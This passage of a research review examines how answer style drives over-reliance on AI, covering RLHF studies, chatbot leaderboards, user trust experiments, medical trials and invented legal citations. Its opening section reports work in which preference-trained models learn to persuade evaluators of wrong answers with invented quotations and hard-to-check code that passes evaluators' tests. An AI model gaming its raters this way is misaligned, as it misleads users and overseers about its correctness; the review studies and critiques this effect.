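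In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether preference training also makes wrong answers more convincing to people. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common form of preference training. The researchers used two tasks with known correct answers. In one, a 7-billion-parameter model answered a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. In the other, a model of the same size wrote a program to solve a problem.

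For the reading task, they trained one version with a general reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes and another with one based on people's judgements of similar arguments. For programming, the reward depended on passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had found that people check programs with a few simple tests.

They then recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python. The readers had three minutes to judge each answer with the passage in front of them. The students had ten minutes per program and could run it. Neither group knew whether an answer came from before or after preference training.

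| | Reading, general reward | Reading, task-specific reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, in points | 9.4 | 6.0 | 14.3 |
| Wrong answers approved, before | 46.7% | 41.0% | 29.6% |
| Wrong answers approved, after | 70.2% | 65.1% | 47.9% |
| All judgements mistaken, before | 40.8% | 42.9% | 31.3% |
| All judgements mistaken, after | 48.2% | 58.5% | 45.7% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward, the readers ended up wrong more often than chance. The readers used the full three minutes both before and after, and the students spent slightly longer on the later programs, so they weren't putting in less effort.

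The later models' arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and included more believable invented evidence, such as quotations and statistics. Their programs had more tangled logic and were harder to read, but often passed every test the students wrote. In one case, the later program fooled the evaluator even though it passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier one. Correcting for length or headings would not have exposed what convinced people, because it wasn't always polish.

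*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) argues that the reading experiment gave the model little chance to learn to answer correctly. The training code cut each story to about 480 tokens, and by GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model didn't see the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding plausible but not for being true. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the resulting models gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

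They then repeated the general-reward version with a newer base model (Llama 3.1), written reasoning before the answer, and the whole story available to both models. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. This is strong evidence that preference training can improve correctness when the reward model has the information needed to check an answer.

Chandna and colleagues don't entirely refute the original study. They didn't repeat its human evaluation, so nobody knows how convincing the new model's remaining errors would be. As a check, they also put the original faults back into their improved setup, so that the model saw only a drastically shortened story and the reward model saw none of it. The reward still rose during training, but accuracy stayed near chance instead of falling. They define reward hacking as a rising reward with falling accuracy, so they conclude that none occurred. But this result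 looks similar to Wen and colleagues' main finding, which was that approval rose with no real rise in accuracy.

The programming result is also harder to dismiss. The training code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited solution length, which may have encouraged dense programs. But Chandna and colleagues write that they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect.

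*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, an online version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They argue that their setup was realistic because many developers can't afford to train on long texts and human raters rarely have time to check long sources. The second point is reasonable, but the original paper did not mention that the reward model never saw the story. Its results are best read as showing what can happen when the source of the reward can't check the answer. They are weak evidence of how often ordinary preference training has this effect.

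Gudibande and colleagues' imitation models copied an assured style from ChatGPT. Wen and colleagues' models had no such teacher during preference training, but they became more convincing because convincing answers received higher rewards. Better example answers would not prevent this, so developers also need to make sure that the people or models rating answers can recognise wrong ones.

### When style is part of the quality

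Length and formatting often help users, although style control treats them as distractions. A list of steps is easier to follow than a dense paragraph, and an answer about a drug may be longer because it mentions a dangerous interaction. Writing out its reasoning can also make a model more accurate. LMSYS cites this as an example of something that increases both length and quality, and acknowledges that its method can't separate the two.

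Scale AI's leaderboard illustrates the risk. Its users tended to prefer answers that took longer to load, perhaps because the wait suggested careful thought, so Scale AI also corrects for loading time. But models that reason before answering take longer, and the report found that Claude models with extended thinking beat the versions without it on difficult prompts. Correcting for loading time alone moved the thinking version of Claude Opus 4.1 from second place to seventh. The correction may have removed some of the credit it earned for better answers.

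Whether to use the correction depends on what the ranking is for. Someone choosing a chatbot to draft letters will get answers in each model's usual length and format, so the uncorrected ranking is more relevant. The corrected ranking is more useful for judging whether a new model is more capable or only wordier. If the two rankings disagree, a fairer test would vary the style directly, for example by rewriting each answer at several lengths with the same facts. LMSYS planned randomised trials of this kind.

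Neither ranking is enough for medical or legal questions. A voter who doesn't notice a wrong dose in a long answer may not notice it in a short one either, and the correction doesn't change that vote. Developers can also apply length corrections to the reward model during training, as Dubois and colleagues suggest. This would weaken the incentive to pad answers, but it would not reward correct doses unless the raters could recognise them.

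## How fluent answers lead people to rely on them too much

Ordinary readers respond to style much as raters do. When researchers made an AI's answers longer, more confident or warmer, people became more willing to believe or accept them. The extra length did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Only a few experiments isolate style this way, however. Many others change whether people have AI advice at all, or how much information comes with it. Accepting more answers can also improve people's decisions when the AI is usually right.

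### Trust, reliance and over-reliance

*Why Would You Suggest That?* (Sharma, Siu and colleagues, 2024) defines trust, following Lee and See, as the attitude that someone or something will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person could lose out. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) distinguishes trust from reliance, which is an act, such as using an AI's answer. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) defines over-reliance as accepting an AI's output when it is wrong, or handing it a decision it is not fit to make. Under-reliance is rejecting output that is right.

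Trust and reliance often go together. In an experiment in *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), people who trusted chatbots more in general also agreed more often with the chatbot they were using. But one can change without the other. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface that matches the claims in an AI's answers about research papers with the evidence for them. Its 26 users reported less trust in the AI than they did with a plainer interface, but showed no clear change in how much they relied on it. With so few people, the experiment could have missed a modest change.

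Trust ratings can also fail to reflect a serious fault in an answer. Sharma and colleagues asked 99 people to judge AI-written news headlines with various kinds of explanation, including deliberately false ones written by the model. When people rated the answers one at a time, they trusted those with false explanations about as much as the rest. They ranked these answers lower only when they compared several side by side, which chatbot users rarely do.

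### Accepting too much and failing to tell answers apart

A reader can accept too many answers overall or fail to tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose an AI gives 100 answers, of which 75 are right. With short explanations, a reader accepts 80% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones. Longer explanations raise both rates by 12 percentage points.

| | Right answers accepted (of 75) | Wrong answers accepted (of 25) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
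|---|---|---|---|
| Short explanations | 60 | 15 | 70 |
| Long explanations | 69 | 18 | 76 |
| A reader who accepts everything | 75 | 25 | 75 |
| A reader who tells answers apart better | 69 | 10 | 84 |

A decision is correct if the reader accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one. With long explanations, the reader accepts three more wrong answers, so over-reliance has increased. But the reader also makes six more correct decisions, because there were more right answers to accept. The reader is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, since the gap between their acceptance rates is still 20 points and about a fifth of the accepted answers are wrong in both cases.

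More generally, let q be the share of answers that are right, and suppose acceptance of right and wrong answers rises by the same amount, d. The share of correct decisions then changes by

`(2q − 1) · d`

With q = 0.75 and d = 0.12, this is a gain of six points. If only 25 of the 100 answers were right, the reader would lose six points from the same change. So a style that makes people accept more answers can help or harm them, depending on how reliable the AI is.

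Whether the reader is better off also depends on the stakes. The reader accepted nine more right answers and three more wrong ones. They are worse off if accepting a wrong answer does more than three times as much harm as accepting a right one does good, as might happen with a wrong drug dose.

### Experiments that change only the style

Three experiments varied the length, stated confidence and warmth of answers while changing little else, so they are directly relevant to the claim that readers infer competence from style.

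*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) studied length and confidence with 301 participants. Each participant saw 40 questions with an AI's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, and the models got between 50% and 63% right.

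The first 122 participants saw the models' ordinary explanations. The researchers measured how well people told right answers from wrong ones using the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. The participants scored between 0.59 and 0.60, while the models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78. Those probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but the models' explanations conveyed little of it to readers.

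The other 179 participants saw altered explanations, which began with a statement that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure. Some explanations were long, with a median of 64 to 115 words depending on the model. Others were short, at 24 to 34 words, or consisted only of the answer and the statement of confidence, at about nine words. People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in those with none, and more confident still in answers with long ones. But the average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, which was moderate evidence of no difference under the researchers' statistical test.

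This is the pattern in the worked example, where a longer explanation makes readers more likely to accept an answer but no better at judging whether it's correct. The experiment doesn't isolate length perfectly, because longer explanations also give more reasons, which people may have found persuasive. But the extra text did not make their confidence more accurate. Because the researchers chose so many difficult questions, the study may exaggerate how much people overestimate AI in everyday use, though the difficulty of the questions wouldn't explain the effect of length.

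Yazan and colleagues tested the effect of warm wording by giving 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that was wrong about half the time. Participants could also search the web. Some participants saw neutral answers, and others saw the same answers rewritten with emojis, emotional words and the opening "Amazing question!". The warm wording roughly doubled the odds that a participant would agree with a wrong answer.

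Yazan and colleagues emphasise wrong answers because the effect of warmth on agreement was statistically significant only for those (p = 0.03), but the estimated effect for right answers was nearly as large (p = 0.057). Warmth therefore seems to have raised agreement with both right and wrong answers, much as length raised confidence. The evidence is fairly weak, since the effect across all answers was not significant and people with the warm chatbot did not clearly get fewer questions right.

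In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) varied only the phrase that expresses confidence. They recruited 45 people fluent in English and French, 45 in English and German, and 45 in English and Japanese. Participants saw a difficult geography question and only the beginning of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's...". They then chose whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer.

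| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People relied on strongly worded answers | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| GPT-4o's strongly worded answers that were wrong | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B's strongly worded answers that were wrong | 38% | 63% | 77% | 70% |

The error rates come from a separate test on exam questions. GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese than in English, but the bilingual participants relied on hedged answers more often in Japanese. Perhaps hedging is so common in Japanese that readers treat it as politeness.

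Rathi and colleagues estimate the risk of over-reliance by multiplying the rate of reliance by the rate of error. For GPT-4o, this gives 7.5% in English and 11.7% in Japanese. For Llama 3.1 8B, which does not officially support Japanese, it gives 55% in that language. The calculation assumes that people accept right and wrong answers equally often, since participants never saw a complete answer. Relying on confident wording can be reasonable, since GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were right at least 84% of the time in these four languages, but it is much more dangerous with a model that sounds sure and is often wrong.

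### When readers interpret doubt correctly

People pay attention when a model expresses doubt. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, participants were least confident in answers marked "not sure", more confident in those marked "somewhat sure", and most confident in those marked "sure". This happened with all three models, even though the researchers had assigned the wording without regard to the models' real confidence.

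The researchers then reanalysed the results, keeping only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. Compared with people who had read the ordinary explanations, readers in these cases made better calibrated estimates and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Responding to confident wording therefore helps readers when the wording reflects how confident the model is. This was a simulation based on existing responses, so a new group of readers might behave differently.

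Recognising a doubtful answer did not help people find a better one. Participants in the multiple-choice experiments also gave their own answers, and they chose the AI's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of the same questions. Even when the wording matched the model's confidence, participants' own answers were no more accurate. Someone who doubts an answer but doesn't know enough to correct it can only look elsewhere or leave the question open.

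### Giving up "I don't know"

People seem much less willing to leave a question unanswered once an AI has offered an answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, report five experiments from July 2026 with 3,132 participants. All participants got the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an animated film, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that the AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong.

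In the first four experiments, participants with access to the AI could decide whether to consult it, but in the last, its advice appeared automatically. In the last three experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer.

| Share of questions declined | No AI | AI | No AI, money at stake | AI, money at stake |
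|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live AI, on request | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| Recorded AI answers, on request | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| With confidence ratings | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| With reminders of the stakes | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| Advice shown automatically | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

Without money at stake, people with AI access got 9.2% of the questions right, compared with 27.5% of those without it, so the advice must have replaced some right answers people would otherwise have given. One experiment also measured confidence, which averaged 76 out of 100 for people with AI and 30 for people without it.

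People were more careful when money was at stake. In the experiment with reminders, they asked for advice on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and their share of right answers rose from 11% to 16%. Money raised the share of declined questions by similar amounts with and without AI, although Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted a smaller effect when AI was available. The increases were too small to undo the effect of access to AI. With money at stake, participants with AI got about 76% of the questions wrong, which implies an average loss of 36 cents over six questions. Participants without AI lost about 3 cents.

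Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation because the AI was usually wrong, but participants had no feedback and could not know that. Someone whose usual chatbot was reliable had some reason to expect a good answer, and newer models did often answer the easier questions correctly. The experiments show how much harm deferring to bad advice does, but not that deferring was unreasonable. Nobody has yet tested whether people stop answering "I don't know" as readily when the advice is usually right.

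These experiments vary access to AI, but no group saw the same advice in a hesitant or clumsy form, so the experiments don't test whether readers infer competence from style. People may have answered "I don't know" less often because the AI sounded fluent, or because it gave them something to write down.

### Giving people more to go on

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether showing people how an AI reached its advice helps them spot its mistakes. In the study, 240 people judged whether used cars were reasonably priced, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time, as in the worked example. Everyone saw the AI's overall verdict. Depending on their group, participants also saw a written explanation, separate verdicts based on the photographs and the car's specifications, or both.

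| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 67.8% | 56.2% | 61.8% |
| Separate verdicts and explanations | 77.4% | 64.6% | 66.9% |

With the richest display, people followed right advice 9.6 percentage points more often and wrong advice 8.4 points more often. They made more correct decisions mainly because they agreed more often with an AI that was usually right. The increase in following wrong advice was not statistically significant in the comparison of all four groups, but people showed no sign of getting better at spotting errors.

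Participants followed the AI more when the separate verdicts agreed, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that its advice was no more accurate in those cases. They were not more cautious when the verdicts disagreed. Agreement between two sources is often good evidence outside an experiment, so the participants were applying a sensible rule where it didn't work. The experiment changed the information people received, so it doesn't isolate the effect of style.

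The kind of explanation may matter more than the amount. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) gave people difficult science and mathematics problems with AI answers, half of which were wrong. Each group had 25 people. The acceptance rates for wrong answers below follow from the paper's accuracy figures.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
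|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| Argument that the answer is right | 75% | 58% |
| Full reasoning trace | 76% | 55% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces persuade people without informing them, and that only two-sided arguments help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The second conclusion is stronger than their figures support. People who read the traces accepted many more right answers and hardly any more wrong ones. They judged 60.4% of answers correctly, the same share as people who read both sides. People who read the two-sided arguments accepted wrong answers least often, which makes these arguments a promising choice where errors could do serious harm. But the groups were small, and the explanations differed in content as well as style.

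### Evidence and abstention

People seem to do better when they can check an answer on the spot. In a January 2026 paper, Warren and colleagues asked 208 people to review an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims. Half of the verdicts were wrong. For each claim, participants could open two documents containing the evidence, and they could either use the AI's verdict or do more research.

Participants used 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. The gap was about 12 points in the car-price experiment, although the tasks were very different. The type of explanation made no clear difference. Nearly two-thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim.

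All participants had access to the documents, so the experiment can't show that the evidence caused the better judgements. Choosing to do more research also carried no penalty, which may have encouraged caution. Participants still accepted more than a third of the wrong verdicts, even though the evidence was a click away.

Everyday chatbot answers are rarely this easy to check. Biswas and Lin studied 368,644 real exchanges in which a user replied to a checkable answer or recommendation. About 32% of the answers appealed to an outside authority, such as research or experts, but only 1.3% contained a written web address. Users asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7% of exchanges. In the other 71%, users did not necessarily over-rely on the answers, since one can't tell from the records whether the answers were right or whether users checked them elsewhere. Quick acceptance can also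 be a sensible way to save time, as *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) acknowledges.

An AI can also decline to give advice. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (October 2026), Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues studied 455 people who each made eight financial decisions. One group always received advice. The other learned that the AI would advise only when it judged its input useful, and the AI then withheld advice on two decisions. On the last two decisions, both groups received advice, and the researchers measured how often people changed their choice to match it.

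Among people who rated themselves as financially expert, acceptance of advice rose from 38% when advice was always given to 53% when it was sometimes withheld. Among everyone else, it fell from 73% to 68%, which could be due to chance. Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that the self-rated experts accepted advice more often because they had less of it to evaluate, which took less mental effort.

The researchers withheld advice at random and gave only sound advice. The experts accepted more advice even though the abstentions carried no information about its quality. People might also accept more advice from a model that abstains often, even if it is no better at abstaining when it would be wrong. The experiment can't show whether abstention helps people spot bad advice, because it included none.

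### The cost of accepting too little

Rejecting good advice can do as much harm as accepting bad advice. In the car-price experiment, people wrongly rejected the AI's advice in 20.8% of all decisions and wrongly followed it in about 15%. Even with the richest display, they decided correctly only 66.9% of the time, while following every piece of advice would have made them correct 75% of the time. A warning that made them more suspicious of all advice would probably have made their decisions worse.

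Yazan and colleagues found a similar problem when people judged what the chatbot could handle. Participants who thought a question was too difficult for it were less likely to accept its answer, whether right or wrong. Participants who generally trusted chatbots more were more accurate when the chatbot was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

Whether participants checked the chatbot's answers depended mostly on personal habit. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for every question and 63 for none. An answer's correctness had no detectable effect on whether they checked it. Visiting more ordinary websites was not associated with higher accuracy, perhaps because the researchers had chosen questions on which online sources conflict. Consulting more AI sources was associated with higher accuracy, although people who seek a second AI opinion may differ in other ways.

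## Reliance on plausible answers in medicine and law

Most of the experiments on style used trivia, exam questions or car prices, where a mistake does participants little harm. In medicine, accepting a wrong answer can delay treatment, and in law it can lose a case. People in both fields have accepted wrong answers that were well written. But AI advice also improved decisions in several medical trials, and sometimes ignoring good advice was the larger problem.

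### The public and medical questions

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) is a preregistered randomized study of how well chatbots help ordinary people with symptoms. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin summarise the results in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026). The study had 1,298 participants and ten clinical scenarios. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they would normally use.

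| | Models alone | People using a model |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a relevant condition | 94.9% | under 34.5% |
| Chose an appropriate next step | 56.3% | under 44.2% |

People who used a model did no better than the control group. The models alone named a relevant condition in nearly every case, so over-reliance can't be the main reason. The right answer must often have been lost during the conversation, perhaps because people left out symptoms or picked the wrong condition from several the model suggested. Over-reliance could explain more of the mistakes about what to do next, since the models alone were wrong about this in 44% of cases. But these figures don't show how often people followed wrong advice.

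Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, studied wrong advice more directly. They took 150 questions from HealthTap, a site where doctors answer patients, and had GPT-3 answer the same questions. Four doctors rated the AI answers, and the researchers classed 56% as high accuracy and 44% as low. In the main experiment, 96 people each read ten questions, each with one answer, without knowing who had written the answers.

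| | Doctors' answers | AI, high accuracy | AI, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthiness, out of 5 | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Completeness, out of 5 | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice, out of 5 | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

The low-accuracy answers scored about as well as the doctors' answers. In a separate experiment, people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right about half the time, and their confidence averaged nearly 4 out of 5.

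One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, because the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which needs a drain. GPT-3 answered that the surgery might help but that "this is not guaranteed", which sounds careful but misses the cause of the problem.

The study probably overstates how gullible the public is. An answer counted as low accuracy if three doctors rated it "maybe" and the fourth "yes", so some of these answers may have been incomplete rather than wrong. The doctors also knew that an AI had written the answers. In a follow-up, doctors who knew the source rated AI answers as less accurate than doctors' answers, while six other doctors who didn't know the source saw no significant difference. The HealthTap answers were also a low standard for comparison, and one begins "2 difficulties with: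 this question". Still, readers judged 87% of the low-accuracy answers valid, which is far too many even if some were valid.

The three kinds of answer were about equally long, so length can't explain these ratings. In *Right, No Matter Why*, Sergeeva, Sergeeva and colleagues (2023) separated the effect of an AI's verdict from the effect of a persuasive explanation for it. In their study, 300 people rated how far they believed ten health statements, saw the AI's verdict on each, and rated the statements again. Half of the verdicts were wrong. One group saw only the verdict. Another also saw a poor explanation, which was vague, irrelevant or supported the opposite conclusion. A third also saw a plausible explanation, written by ChatGPT.

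| | Verdict only | Poor explanation | Plausible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved towards the AI's verdict | 58% | 60% | 69% |
| Changed their mind about whether the statement was true | 24% | 25% | 35% |
| Correct majorities that became wrong, out of three | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The percentages are averages over the ten statements. Most people who moved towards the AI's answer would probably have done so without any explanation. But the plausible explanations moved enough additional people to turn all three correct majorities into incorrect ones. Participants had little reason to be careful, since mistakes had no consequences for them.

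### Doctors who receive flawed advice

Doctors can judge medical advice better than most chatbot users, but they too sometimes follow wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations.

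| | Unaltered recommendations | Errors in three of six |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, the differences were 14 and 18 points. These averages include the three cases without planted errors, so the effect on the other three must have been larger. If both groups did equally well on the unaltered cases, the errors reduced correct diagnoses on the altered cases from about 90% to 62%. The doctors evidently caught many of the errors but, despite their training, missed the rest.

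The trial had no group without AI, so it measures the harm of bad advice only relative to good advice. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) did include a group that saw no explanations. Among its 111 medical students, misleading AI explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it.

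In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, by contrast, 185 students did better on average after using AI. Accuracy improved for 65 of them and worsened for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than did the students whose accuracy hadn't changed. They seem to have noticed that the AI had changed their answers, but not whether the new answers were better.

### Trials in which AI helped

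The benefits can be as large as the harms. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 doctors in Pakistan with AI training worked on up to six written cases. Those with a language model scored 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those with only conventional resources, and took about the same time. The model alone scored 11.5 points more than the doctors who used it, so they would have scored higher by following it more closely.

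Sound AI advice raised doctors' scores by about 28 points in one trial. In the other, flawed advice lowered scores by about 28 points per affected case, assuming the errors affected only those cases. On this rough comparison, bad advice cancelled the benefit of AI but didn't leave doctors much worse off than they would have been without it. The trials used different doctors and may have used different cases, so the true balance could be better or worse.

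Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, had earlier found almost no benefit. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, their 50 doctors scored a median of 76% with a language model and 74% without, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions AI training as a possible reason other trials found larger benefits. The doctors in Pakistan also had a much lower score without AI, which left more room for improvement.

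Written cases leave out much of what happens in a clinic. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits to clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi. Clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete an internship, handle most of the care. The AI Consult tool sends the officer's notes to GPT-4o at several points in a visit and returns a green, yellow or red signal. Only red interrupts the officer. Because the tool reviews the officer's notes, the officer writes down a diagnosis before the AI comments on it, which may make officers less likely to accept whatever the AI suggests.

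Independent doctors who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors when officers had the tool. That is about one diagnostic error avoided per 18 visits and one treatment error per 14. When GPT-4.1 graded the visits, the reductions were larger, at 19% and 22%. Several of the researchers work for Penda Health or OpenAI, so both companies had an interest in the results.

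Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then tested AI Consult in a randomized trial with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients. Their 2026 paper, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, reports that treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the estimate favoured the tool, but the difference could still be due to chance.

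The results for quality of care were mixed. Experts who reviewed 2,000 records were more likely to approve of the diagnosis and the treatment plan when the officer had used the tool, with odds about 1.7 times as high for each. However, the tool also led officers to write fuller notes, which can make the same decision look better. Antibiotic use and treatment of high blood pressure did not clearly improve.

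Officers in this trial seem to have relied on the AI too little. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3%, and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered 71.6% of these decisions unjustified, so the officers' usual mistake was probably to disregard good advice.

NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes an alert that an officer did follow. She thought a four-month-old boy had a cold, until the tool flagged his raised heart rate and prompted her to check his heart. She heard an abnormal sound through her stethoscope, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. She could check the AI's suggestion within a minute, so she did not have to trust it.

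### Warnings and more specific signals

Many chatbots display a general warning that they can be wrong. *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested such a warning with 186 medical students. In each of three cases, students chose between two diagnoses. The researchers then showed them an argument for the other diagnosis and attributed it to ChatGPT. Students who saw the warning changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time, compared with 15.3% for those who didn't.

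The title overstates this result, because the students were not over-relying on the AI. On a scale from 0 (ignoring advice) to 1 (adopting it fully), they averaged 0.15, half the average in earlier research on advice-taking. A warning could therefore do little to make them more cautious, and the trial doesn't show how one would affect people who trust a chatbot too much. The estimate was also too imprecise to rule out that the warning halved or doubled the odds of a changed diagnosis. And because the researchers had made every case ambiguous, a student who changed diagnosis was not necessarily wrong.

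In their review, Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they considered. They describe an experiment with 400 people in which a permanent disclaimer and two other measures reduced over-reliance in some settings but generally did not make people better at deciding when to rely on the AI.

Signals about individual answers are more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training had access to ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations for six cases. The recommendations for three of the cases contained planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. Three language models from different families supplied the ratings. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the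 group that saw only the recommendations.

The traffic lights probably caused most of the effect, since a doctor can't use a single benchmark figure to decide which of six recommendations to doubt. But the trial tested the signals together, so this is uncertain. The method also depends on the other models detecting the error. They may detect a planted error more easily than a natural one, because models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes.

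### Invented citations in court

Lawyers can catch a citation invented by a model by looking up the case, but many have not done so. Blanchard and colleagues note that on 14 May 2026, Damien Charlotin's database listed 1,434 legal cases worldwide involving AI hallucinations. The count can't be turned into an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people wrote with AI or how many false citations went unnoticed.

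Courts have responded with several kinds of sanction. A federal court in New York sanctioned lawyers for invented citations in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), so the risk was public knowledge well before the later Canadian cases. In *Zhang v. Chen* (2024), a lawyer in British Columbia submitted cases invented by ChatGPT in a child custody dispute, and the court ordered the lawyer to pay costs and audit all their files. In *Ko v. Li* (2025), an Ontario judge ordered a lawyer to explain why the court should not find them in contempt. Blanchard and colleagues observe that courts treat such filings as the professional's failure to check, not as an excusable fault in the tool.

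Similar errors have appeared in a court's own work. In late July 2025, Julien Xavier Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, withdrew an entire opinion. *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* (Gultekin-Várkonyi, 2026) presents it as an example of AI fabrication. The opinion contained invented quotations, misdescribed earlier rulings, cited a case that seems never to have existed, and attributed statements to the defendants that they had not made. These errors could have misled other courts, since judges and lawyers look to earlier decisions for guidance.

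People without legal training are less likely to notice such errors. In January 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission issued a final order against DoNotPay, with a penalty of $193,000, for marketing its chatbot as equivalent to a human lawyer without evidence. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

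Gultekin-Várkonyi argues that lawyers should use generative AI only with strong restraint. The court cases are good evidence that lawyers need to check every citation, but weaker evidence for restraint in general, because courts record the filings that AI spoiled and not those it improved. The article also cites an estimate that 79% of law firms had integrated AI by 2025. If that is roughly right, the known cases are probably a small share of the legal work done with AI, though they may also be a small share of the errors in that work.

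### Do medical models know more medicine?

A model's label can also encourage people to rely on it. Several comparisons suggest that a model trained for medicine often doesn't give better medical advice than a general one, though a patient or doctor might reasonably expect it to.

*Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024) compared seven medical language models with the models they were built from. The researchers chose the best prompt for each model separately and accounted for chance differences. With three worked examples in the prompt, the medical models did better in 12.1% of comparisons, tied in 49.8% and did worse in 38.2%. The worked examples show both models how to answer, so a medical model can't do better merely because it was trained on the format.

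An extended version, *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024), found little improvement on questions about real clinical notes either. Two medical models were exceptions to the general pattern, and their training data included medical questions and answers, often as conversations, as well as journal articles.

Studies from 2025 point the same way:

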